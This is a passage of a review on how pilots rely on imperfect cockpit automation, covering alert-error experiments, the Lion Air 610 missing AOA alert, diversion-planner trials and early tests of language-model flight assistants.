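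Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to fly to targets and report on them, search camera images for small camouflaged objects, and watch four system gauges for failures, which occurred ten times over the mission. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that sounded an alert for every failure and gave no false warnings. A third group's aid gave three false warnings and missed one failure, and a fourth group's aid gave one false warning and missed three failures. The pilots with an aid knew whether it was perfect and, if not, whether it tended to give false warnings or miss failures.

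| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false warnings | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, light workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, heavy workload | No alert | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, light workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

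The first two rows fit Meyer's theory well. Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but when an alert sounded, they looked as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots who had learned to expect false warnings took four times as long to look.

The pilots with the perfect aid spent less than 6% of their looking time on the gauges. That was sensible, since their aid never failed, but they would also have had the most trouble spotting a first miss. A pilot whose real aid has worked for years may be in a similar position.

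Pilots with the miss-prone aid still missed some failures themselves, even though they knew the aid could miss them. They caught every failure when their workload was light. When they were busiest, inspecting a target, they caught 58%, compared with 92% for pilots without an aid. Each group had only about ten pilots and there were few failures, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

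### Whether false warnings also change how people treat silence

The drone study provided slight evidence against Meyer's theory. Pilots with the false-warning aid looked at the gauges about as much as those with no aid, although their aid missed only one failure. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test with 32 students in four groups. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick and monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To check whether the gauge was within limits, they had to work out its reading and compare it with a target value and a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After 20 practice trials, they completed 80 more, and the system failed in half of those.

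One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The false-warning aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false warnings. The miss-prone aid never gave a false warning but announced only eight of the 40 failures. The researchers again told the students which kind of error to expect.

The students rarely trusted the miss-prone aid's silence, accepting it only 5% of the time when the aid missed a failure. By contrast, students whose aid gave false warnings went along with 35% of them. When the miss-prone aid did give a warning, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so its misses had not reduced their compliance. The false-warning group took 1.69 seconds to respond to true warnings, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first.

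A missing warning produced hardly any false confidence in this study, but the students knew that the miss-prone aid missed failures, and a failure was present in 44% of the cases where it gave no warning. The result could easily mislead readers about emergencies, because the dangerous case in a cockpit is one where misses are rare and pilots haven't been told about them.

The false-warning aid was always correct when it stayed silent, so students could have concentrated on tracking and ignored the gauge until a warning sounded, but they did not. Before any warning had sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 98 and 131 for the other two groups. False warnings had apparently made the students distrust the aid's silence too, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent.

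Dixon and colleagues offered several explanations. False warnings are noticeable and annoying, so people may decide that an aid is bad without distinguishing between its types of error. The number of alerts may also have disrupted the tracking. Or the students may have been checking the gauge in advance so they could judge the next warning. That would have been reasonable, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and it would not show that they distrusted silence. The researchers doubted this explanation because preparation should have made responses faster, and these students were slower. But if the gauge was hard to read and false warnings were frequent, students could have prepared and still hesitated.

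*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) reported a later experiment that supported Meyer. The researchers gave 88 participants a flight task and a secondary task with a warning system, which everyone used at both 90% and 60% reliability. The system's errors were mainly false warnings for some participants and mainly misses for others, and the researchers also divided people into high-risk and low-risk groups. False warnings changed compliance but not reliance, while misses changed only reliance.

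The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect passes through another. False warnings lowered compliance partly by lowering trust. For misses, the evidence favoured an effect on reliance that did not pass through trust. Chancey and colleagues had predicted this because they expected trust to matter when a person faces an obvious choice and something is at risk. A pilot who gets a warning must choose whether to act on it, but no such choice arises when the system is silent. If that is right, a trust questionnaire could fail to capture much of how silence affects a pilot, which would also help to explain why Skitka's students rated their aid poorly but still depended on it.

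The separation was not perfect even here, because false warnings indirectly affected reliance through trust in the high-risk group. Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, appears to describe the same experiment and traces this effect through people's judgements of how well the system performed and how it worked. An emergency is closer to the high-risk condition, so the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found may matter more in an emergency than the overall result suggests.

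Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect automated aid. On average, people accepted 60% of silences (cases where the aid gave no warning) without checking. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, unchecked acceptance rose by about nine points. Schuler found no significant difference between this increase and the corresponding one for warnings. People seemed to switch from mostly checking silences to mostly accepting them when about 60% were correct, although the figures for checking came from only two studies.

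Schuler regards this pattern as broadly appropriate. That may be true for a laboratory task, but a flight crew would be in serious danger if it stopped checking when a hazard was present in four of every ten cases without a warning. Laboratory studies make hazards far more common than they are in flight, because otherwise there would be too few to study. Researchers also often tell participants when they were wrong. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. A pilot who misses a fault that later clears itself may never find out.

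All of these experiments are consistent with the view that when people know a system has missed problems, they check more when it gives no warning. The dispute is mostly about whether false warnings also have this effect. None of the studies shows that people adjust to misses they have not discovered, and Skitka's results suggest that a general caution is not enough to make them do so.

### Where to set the warning threshold

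Most warning systems compare a reading with a threshold, which the designer has to choose. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but produces more false warnings. The table continues the fuel-leak example, again with a 30% chance of a leak beforehand. Each row uses the same sensor with a different threshold.

| Threshold | Leaks detected | False-warning rate | Chance of a leak after silence | Chance of a leak after a warning |
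|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16% | 0.5% | 73% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 2.2% | 89% |
| High | 83% | 1% | 6.9% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold makes silence a more reliable sign of safety but makes warnings less reliable. The threshold makes no difference for a danger the aid does not monitor, so the risk of that danger after silence is 30% in every row.

If missing a danger does 19 times as much harm as a false warning, the threshold that minimises expected harm is the reading at which the chance of danger is 1 in 20. This reasoning leads to low thresholds, and Wickens and colleagues note that designers have generally chosen them. But real dangers are rare. If a leak occurs on one flight in 1,000, the middle setting gives about 53 false warnings for every true one, and a lower threshold gives even more.

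The calculation also assumes that pilots react to every warning in the same way, but in the experiments they did not. In the drone study, pilots who had learned to expect false warnings took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, and under heavy workload they detected fewer failures than pilots with the miss-prone aid. A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses may therefore lose some of the benefit, because sceptical crews are slow to act on true warnings. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false warnings harm overall performance more than misses do.

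That conclusion is too general. Schuler describes two 2007 experiments by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots tracked a target while an imperfect aid monitored for conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots performed better when the aid gave four false warnings for every miss than when false warnings and misses were equally common. A false warning about nearby traffic may do less harm than one in Dixon's task if a pilot can dismiss it with a quick look at the display. This suggests a low warning threshold makes most sense when the crew can check a warning quickly.

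People may also react strongly to small changes in how often the absence of a warning correctly means there is no problem. Schuler cites a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which unchecked acceptance of silence fell by about a quarter when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. Compliance with warnings fell by a similar amount only when the share of correct warnings dropped from 90% to 70%. So a crew that learns of even a few missed warnings may start checking much more, which is a reason to tell crews about them.

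### The inactive alert on Lion Air flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert labelled "AOA DISAGREE" should warn the pilots when the sensors' readings differ, but it could not do so on Lion Air flight 610.

The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), an automated flight-control system called MCAS had pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false information. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, blamed a combination of the misaligned sensor, the aircraft's design, weak oversight of its certification, and failures in pilot reporting and training (Bellamy, 2019).

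The official report, as reproduced by World of Aviation, lists the missing alert among the contributing factors. Boeing had not enabled it correctly while developing the aircraft. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and nobody caught the mistake. When the aircraft flew with that sensor, the alert did not appear, so the crew could not record it and maintenance staff could not use it to help find the fault. According to The Independent, the sensor had already caused trouble the day before the accident, when a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped the crew deal with it, but Lion Air kept the aircraft in service.

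In the terms of the fuel-leak example, the designers intended to monitor this danger, but the alert did not work on this aircraft, so its silence was no evidence that the sensors agreed. Anyone who assumed the alert worked and noticed that it had not appeared would have had a reason to look for the fault elsewhere. The KNKT drew the more modest conclusion that the missing alert deprived maintenance staff of a clue, which does not assume that anyone felt reassured.

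It is less clear whether the alert would have helped during the final flight. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes Boeing's position that the alert was not essential to flying the aircraft. The crew also faced other warnings. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* recounts an earlier conclusion by US investigators that Boeing and the FAA had underestimated how much a flood of visual and audible warnings would slow pilots down. One more message might have identified the fault or taken up time the crew did not have. Although the flight is a good example of a missing warning, it does not clearly show a crew taking that absence as a sign of safety.

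An accident also cannot show how confident a crew was. Pilots who do not investigate a sensor may be sure that it works, or they may strongly suspect that it is faulty but be too busy trying to keep the nose up. The flight data would look much the same in either case. A voice recording can capture doubts that pilots express aloud, as it did with the Southwest crew, but if they express none, that is only weak evidence that they had none. Investigators also have no matching flight on which the alert worked, so they cannot compare how crews behaved with and without it.

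## Diversion planners tested with professional pilots

In a simulator, researchers can give several groups of pilots the same emergency, change only the advice, and compare their decisions, which accident investigators can't do. Diversion planners suit this kind of test because a planner names one airport as the best, and researchers can give that airport a problem the planner has no data about.

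### How a planner scores airports

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a planner that ran on a tablet next to an Airbus A320 simulator. It lists the surrounding airports in a table, with columns for runways, weather, airport operations, flight time and the fuel left on arrival. When the pilot enters the type of emergency, the planner applies criteria for that type, such as a minimum amount of fuel.

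The planner gives each airport a subscore for each criterion. It subtracts more points when an airport falls short of a criterion than it adds when the airport exceeds it by the same amount. It then multiplies each subscore by a weight, adds up the results, sorts the airports by total and recommends up to three. The planner highlights a criterion in yellow if the airport barely meets it and in red if the airport fails it.

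In an invented example with three criteria, an airport gains one point for every 10% by which it beats a criterion and loses three points for every 10% by which it falls short.

| Criterion | Weight | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time of at most 30 minutes | 0.5 | 24 minutes: +2 | 27 minutes: +1 |
| At least 400 metres of spare runway | 0.3 | 480 metres: +2 | 440 metres: +1 |
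| Crosswind of at most 15 knots | 0.2 | 18 knots: −6 | 12 knots: +2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Airport B ranks first because A's crosswind is over the limit. Pilots can edit the criteria. If this pilot raises the crosswind limit to 20 knots, A's total becomes 1.8 and B's 1.6, so A ranks first.

A factor with no column effectively has a weight of zero. Even if 20 other aircraft are heading for airport A, its total is still 1.8 and no cell in its row turns red.

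Zhang and colleagues tuned their scoring by hand and used no machine learning. They argue that the scoring has so many criteria that a pilot would find its recommendations about as hard to trace as a neural network's. That seems fair for a pilot in a hurry, although an engineer could still work through the sum.

Other planners estimate risk instead of awarding points. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, describe NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles (370 km) of an aircraft. It calculates the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, based on distance, weather, terrain, wind, braking conditions, the runway's dimensions and the number of people living under the approach path. This probability is easier to understand than a score of 1.8, but it too covers only the factors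 in the model.

### Three emergencies and four versions of the planner

Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and half had carried out no more than one diversion in their careers. Each flew alone and thought aloud. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the planner:

- The *baseline* version showed the table without any evaluation.
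- The *recommendations* version appeared only once there was an emergency, with the airports ranked, the best ones marked and the highlights switched on.
- The *continuous support* version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and adjusted the highlights in an emergency, but never ranked or recommended anything.
- The *combined* version gave these hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

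All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after departure from Geneva, and the planner recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers intended this as good advice that would build some initial trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots followed it.

In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The planner recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The researchers had expected resistance because four other pilots they had consulted beforehand said they would choose Faro or go back to Tenerife.

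All 24 pilots with AI support agreed with the planner and chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight baseline pilots, so the advice probably made no difference. Counting only how often pilots agree with an aid can't show whether they obeyed it blindly or would have made the same choice without it.

In the third emergency, which contained the trap, a power cut closed Hamburg, the destination, about an hour before landing. The planner recommended Hanover, which is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also try to land at Hanover, and the planner had no traffic data. The scenario came from a pilot who had experienced a similar closure in which Hanover filled up.

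The researchers made Hanover tempting by giving the other suitable airports slightly worse weather. They also told any pilot who asked that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said Hanover was already running out of capacity. The pilots who still chose Hanover were therefore those who had not considered traffic.

| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover, citing traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons only |
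|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Combined | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The pilots made these errors even though they were under no time pressure and the researchers had told them that the planner ignored anything its table did not show. The researchers had also encouraged them to think beyond it. Like the students whom Skitka warned about an imperfect monitoring aid, these pilots missed a specific gap despite a general warning.

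### The strength of the Hanover result

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the baseline using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For recommendations, where the split was six against one, the probability was 0.02. They used a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that AI could only make the error more common. A two-sided test gives 0.04.

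Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the error as those without AI, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, which includes 1, or no effect. The interval conflicts with the exact test because it uses an approximation that works poorly with eight pilots in a group. The exact test is better for judging whether there is an effect, but the wide interval shows that the size of any effect is very uncertain.

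The result is also fragile. If one fewer pilot with recommendations had chosen Hanover, the one-sided probability would have been about 0.06. The researchers made three comparisons with the baseline, and strictly correcting for all three would require a probability below 0.017, slightly lower than the one they found.

The results for continuous support (p = 0.14) and the combined version (p = 0.28) were not statistically significant, but groups this small could easily miss a real effect. The results also can't establish that hints protect pilots from bad recommendations, because the same one-sided test comparing the six errors with recommendations alone to the three with the combined version gives a p-value of about 0.16.

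In the table, five baseline pilots cited traffic, compared with two who had recommendations, and that difference also has a one-sided probability of about 0.16. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer. They might have thought of the traffic if they had seriously considered Hanover, so the count may understate how many baseline pilots would have noticed it. Recommendations could stop pilots thinking about traffic, or they could draw attention to Hanover among pilots who would otherwise have chosen Berlin without thinking about traffic at all. The aircraft ends up at a crowded airport either way, but only the first explanation means that the advice made the pilots' thinking worse.

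The pilots' spoken reasoning somewhat supports the first. Three of the eight pilots with recommendations set them aside and worked out their own options, and the two who thought of traffic were both among those three. The recommendations more likely than not increased the error, but by an unknown amount.

The study provides limited evidence about false confidence on a real flight deck. It measured what the pilots overlooked, but nobody asked them how confident they were about Hanover. They also flew without a second pilot, who might have mentioned the traffic.

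### Reasoning backward and forward

Zhang and colleagues explain the errors by the direction in which pilots reason. In *backward reasoning*, the pilot starts with the recommended airport and looks for problems with it. In *forward reasoning*, the pilot starts with the situation, works out what matters and then chooses an airport.

The direction of reasoning could matter at Hamburg. A pilot who reasons backward checks the columns for Hanover's runway, weather and fuel and finds them all acceptable, but nothing in those columns prompts the pilot to consider traffic. A pilot who reasons forward starts from the closure of a large airport and may well ask where the other flights will go.

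Continuous support is meant to encourage forward reasoning by building on pilots' habit of keeping track of nearby airports during normal flight so they have a plan if something goes wrong. When the passenger fell ill, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had already prepared. Six of the eight with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had already made, but only two of those with recommendations alone did so. The others in that group mostly started with the planner's suggestions and checked them.

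These patterns fit the theory, but they come from what pilots happened to say aloud. The researchers note that some of the pilots' strategies were probably too automatic to mention.

The theory also predicts that recommendations should save less time than expected, because an unprepared pilot must stop to check them. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster than the baseline group by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 seconds with the combined version. Only the last two differences were significant at the usual 5% level, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from each other. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the researchers call this significant only at the looser 10% level. The Hamburg closure produced no significant differences.

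Timing began when the pilot opened the planner or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with the continuous or combined version had already done some of the work by then, which explains part of their advantage. Doing that work early is still useful because pilots have the least time during an emergency.

Preparation helped much less when the emergency did not match the plan. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess the airports. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near the destination. Continuous support may therefore help least in the unusual emergencies where a planner is also most likely to lack a relevant fact.

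When the planner did not recommend the airport they wanted, some pilots also removed or relaxed criteria to change its recommendation, much like raising the crosswind limit in the invented example. Those who succeeded took the new recommendation as confirmation. Changing a criterion is reasonable if it was too strict, but the new recommendation is not a second opinion, because the pilot produced it. One pilot tried this and failed, which gave him more information than success would have and prompted him to reconsider his choice.

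### Red highlights on usable runways

Four of the eight pilots with continuous support chose Hanover although their planner never recommended it. The colours may have influenced them. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with "medium to good" braking, which the planner highlighted in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour and either said the braking was not critical or did not mention it. Many pilots with the AI versions also considered it not critical but found the red hard to ignore. One said the red was why she had "looked a bit at Hanover".

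The red highlight was in effect a false warning about Berlin, while Hanover's row was missing a warning about traffic. Both errors made Hanover look better. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false warnings seemed to make people trust an aid less when it gave no warning. In a table of airports, where pilots compare the rows, a false warning about one airport could instead make the lack of warnings about another more reassuring. Some pilots said they felt confirmed in their choice when it had no highlights.

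This is also a reason to doubt that hints are a gentler kind of advice. Eleven of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, often because they felt that recommendations took the decision away from them. One said it would be easy to think "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". All the pilots accepted the highlights, although seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense. But a highlight also reflects a judgement about what matters, and pilots may be less wary of it because it doesn't look like an instruction.

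### A storm route that treated the forecast as certain

An older experiment found a similar problem in route planning, and it casts some doubt on the idea that pilots accept bad advice because they stop looking at alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights on which bad weather blocked the planned route. Ten pilots sketched new routes themselves, one leg at a time, while the computer filled in fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and also saw a suggested route as soon as each flight began.

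On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the suggested route passed between two severe thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not allow for the storms growing or merging. One pilot in the sketching group chose this route, compared with three in the group that could ask the computer for routes and four in the group that received the suggestion automatically.

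*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, states that one of the designs caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct (four out of ten against one out of ten), but the claim is stronger than the data support. If the design had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

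Before deciding, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the other. So those nine had not simply accepted the computer's suggestion. Several of them plotted a better route to the west but rejected that route solely because the forecast included moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms on either side. At least one later told the researchers that he preferred the western route after all.

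Comparing alternatives did not protect the pilots in this case because the display showed the western route's weakness but not the eastern route's. For the same reason, a careful comparison of Berlin and Hanover would not protect them if the display showed red highlights only for Berlin.

The first flight suggests that sketching might help by prompting pilots to consider that the forecast could be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes accepted the computer's path around a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. They had to zoom in to draw each leg, which showed them how close the next one would pass to the bad weather, and their comments showed that they were thinking about possible errors in the forecast. The other group mostly approved the whole route on a national map. Both routes were reasonable,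 so nobody made a serious mistake.

Sketching also led some pilots to worse routes. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than the northern route. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 chose the northern route. On the third flight, one sketcher went around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. For a pilot with little fuel, a poor route of their own could be more dangerous than the computer's.

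Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, say this kind of failure happens because designers can't anticipate every situation in which people will use a system. If they are right, better programming can make such failures rarer but can't eliminate them.

### When the pilot has a fact that the planner lacks

In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had to think of the traffic for themselves. NASA tested an easier case, in which pilots already had the fact that the planner lacked. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, showed 12 commercial pilots six diversions on slides, with options from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. The planner had all the relevant information for three of the diversions. For the other three, it lacked the reason for diverting (a sick passenger, a shattered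 windshield or a loss of cabin pressure), so its best-rated airport was a poor choice.

The researchers shuffled the list of airports, so the pilots ranked them without seeing the planner's order. Some versions also showed the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, and some added its reasons. The researchers measured how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

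| What the planner displayed | Match when the planner had the same facts | Match when it lacked a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Airport and weather information only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The chance of success as well | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| The chance of success and the reasons | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Overall, the match fell from 0.67 to 0.26 when the planner lacked a fact, which was statistically significant. The pilots evidently used what they knew and did not just follow the planner's ratings. Together with the Hanover result, this suggests that pilots compensate much better for a fact the planner lacks when that fact is in front of them than when they have to think of it. But the two studies differ in other ways, and pilots reading slides with no time limit have an unusually good chance to think.

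The 0.42 in the last row is less reassuring, because pilots who saw the planner's reasoning may have moved towards its ranking even though it was missing the most important fact. Ho and colleagues suggest the explanations may have been too convincing. But the differences between the three displays were not significant when the planner lacked a fact, and they note that differences between the scenarios could also explain the increase.

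After each diversion, the pilots rated from one to seven how confident they were in their safety ratings, their best and worst choices, and the suitability of the planner's options. All four confidence ratings were consistently high, and none changed significantly when the planner lacked a fact or explained more. So the pilots disagreed with the planner's ranking without becoming measurably less confident in its options. But with 12 pilots who were all very confident, a small drop would have been hard to detect. It is also unknown whether the pilots were too confident, because the researchers had no independent correct ranking. Their "expert" answer combined the participants' own choices.

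Pilots can also miss things that a planner would catch. Ho and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator study by Meuleau and others in which many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind. Those who chose worse airports to get a long runway tended to crash fatally. In very bad weather, the planner generally helped pilots make faster and better decisions.

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked three pilots to imagine that the planner's best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone the system had missed. One said that a system with so much influence had to recognise such things reliably. Another, asked whether he would worry about missing information, said he wouldn't use a system he had to approach that way, because it would take more of his attention than making the decision himself. It is reasonable to want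 that reliability, but no planner can be guaranteed to cover everything that might matter.

The same three pilots disagreed about displaying satisfied criteria in green. One worried that it would encourage too much trust, while another said that a lot of green would give him a "good feeling" about his choice. The third pointed out that a screenshot from a certified planner could help a pilot defend a decision in court, which gives pilots a reason to follow a planner they doubt. Three interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are.

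The larger group that Zhang and colleagues interviewed asked more about what the planner covered than how it worked. Seventeen of the 32 asked what its evaluations included, such as whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. An explanation of the scoring would have addressed the less common question without showing that the evaluations left out traffic.

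### A displayed chance of success

Sadler and colleagues tested a later version of NASA's planner in a more realistic setting. Twelve experienced airline pilots acted as ground operators, a job that does not yet exist, and had to find airports for six aircraft at once under time pressure. Each pilot worked through six scenarios. In some, the planner gave only a recommended runway and basic runway information. In others, it also showed the chance of landing at the first attempt, either alone or with reasons. If that chance was 55%, the remaining 45% was the chance of having to break off the approach, not of crashing.

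The best available option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft and between a 40% and 65% chance for the other half. The computer recorded whether pilots checked the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation, and whether they looked at any other airport.

| Behaviour | Aircraft | No probability displayed | Probability displayed, with or without reasons |
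|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the information behind the recommendation | Low risk | Just over 60% | 28–34% |
| | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave both a probability and reasons, and least when it gave neither. But adding the reasons made almost no difference to how often they checked, so the change in their behaviour seems to have come from the probability.

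Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots apparently believed an estimate of high risk but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. These two judgments may be consistent. If the recommended airport has a 95% chance of success, no alternative can improve on it by more than five percentage points. If it has a 50% chance, an alternative could be much better, so even a pilot who fully trusts the estimate has good reason to look for one.

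The paper is inconsistent about how risk affected pilots' agreement with the advice, which rose with risk according to the results section but fell according to the discussion. The percentages support the discussion, with agreement of 79–95% for low-risk aircraft and 73–86% for high-risk ones. The abstract also claims that agreement rose with transparency, but that effect was not statistically significant.

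The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it shows that pilots checked less but not that they made more mistakes. For a busy operator with good advice, checking less may be the right choice. It is dangerous when the data are wrong, because the displayed probability depends on the same data as the recommendation. If a runway closed ten minutes ago and the planner has not received the notice, it might still display 95%, which would discourage the pilot from opening the weather broadcast that mentions the closure. If checking always revealed such an error, displaying the probability would raise the share of errors that pilots miss for low-risk aircraft from just under 40% to about 70%.

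Pilots do not appear to have made up for this by using the time they saved to examine the riskier aircraft more closely. They looked at alternatives for those aircraft about as often as before and checked the information behind the recommendations less.

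## Language-model assistants that answer wrongly or stay silent

A pilot can see from a diversion planner's column headings that it does not cover traffic. With a language-model assistant, nothing on the screen shows which questions it can answer correctly. The pilot can ask about almost any subject and get an answer in ordinary words, which could be valuable in an emergency that matches no checklist, but an invented answer can read as smoothly as one taken from the right page of the manual.

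Many of these assistants also do nothing until the pilot asks something, so their silence does not mean that nothing is wrong, just as silence from an aid that does not monitor for fuel leaks does not rule out a leak. Asking more questions only partly helps, because a pilot who suspects a particular fault strongly enough to ask about it could often check the gauge instead.

### How an assistant searches the manuals

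A language model builds its answer from patterns in the text it learned from, without checking the answer against the aircraft's handbook. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a *hallucination*. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which software searches the manuals and passes what it finds to the model.

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe how this works in an assistant for a simulated Airbus A320neo, built at the Stanford laboratory behind the Learjet trials:

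1. Software converts the manuals to text and cuts the text into short, overlapping passages.
2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When the pilot asks a question, or the aircraft raises a master warning or caution, the software converts the query in the same way and picks the 10 closest passages.
4. It adds the flight data, the ECAM messages, and the runways and weather at nearby airports, and sends everything to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the answer.

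An assistant that searches the manual before answering can fail at several points. The search looks for passages that resemble the question, so it may return one about a wet runway when the pilot asks about an icy one. An exception to a rule may be in a passage ranked just too low to reach the model. The manual may not cover the combination of faults. The model can also write something that the passages do not support. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 95% of the time, about one answer in ten will lack a sound basis.

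A master warning or caution activates the LeRAAT assistant, so pilots do not always have to ask it a question first. But those alerts come from the aircraft's existing systems, so a danger that those systems miss will not activate it.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two emergencies, a fuel imbalance in cruise and the loss of two hydraulic pumps on final approach. All three valued its comparison of nearby airports, but they wanted more information about runway directions and notices to pilots, which can announce closed runways. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the assistant resolved the situation faster than those who did not. However, a comparison within a group of three means very little, and a faster response helps only if the advice is good. They describe no test with deliberately wrong answers. They warn that the model can hallucinate, and one of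 their safeguards is to give the pilot the final say, which works only if the pilot can recognise a wrong answer.

### Two simulated take-offs from Telluride

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence so far on wrong answers. The researchers recruited 23 pilots, with a larger share of private pilots and a smaller share of airline pilots than in the US pilot population. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator, playing a commercial pilot who had to take a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 out of Telluride, in the Colorado mountains. The simulated temperature was 39°C, which made the air as thin as it would normally be at about 14,000 feet, so the aircraft could barely climb. A light wind favoured the more dangerous runway, which led towards a dead-end canyon.

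Eleven pilots had an assistant that answered typed or spoken questions. It used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, and retrieved material from the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos, and runway and airspace information. The researchers encouraged these pilots to use it but did not require them to.

The other pilots had LISA, an alerting system the researchers had built. LISA uses fixed rules and machine learning to compare basic flight data, including airspeed, position, fuel and engine speed, with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short spoken and written alerts without the pilot having to ask. Both groups knew they were evaluating automated assistance, but not which system was the comparison.

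In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed and turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) on take-off instead of the normal 2,650 to 2,700. No alarm went off, and the only sign was the low reading on the engine-speed gauge. The only way to pass was to reject the take-off.

In the second, the aircraft worked properly, but the pilot had to set it up correctly and climb to 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. Pilots had two attempts.

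| Outcome | Question-answering assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: avoided the take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Scenario 2: climbed to 14,500 feet | 36% | 100% |

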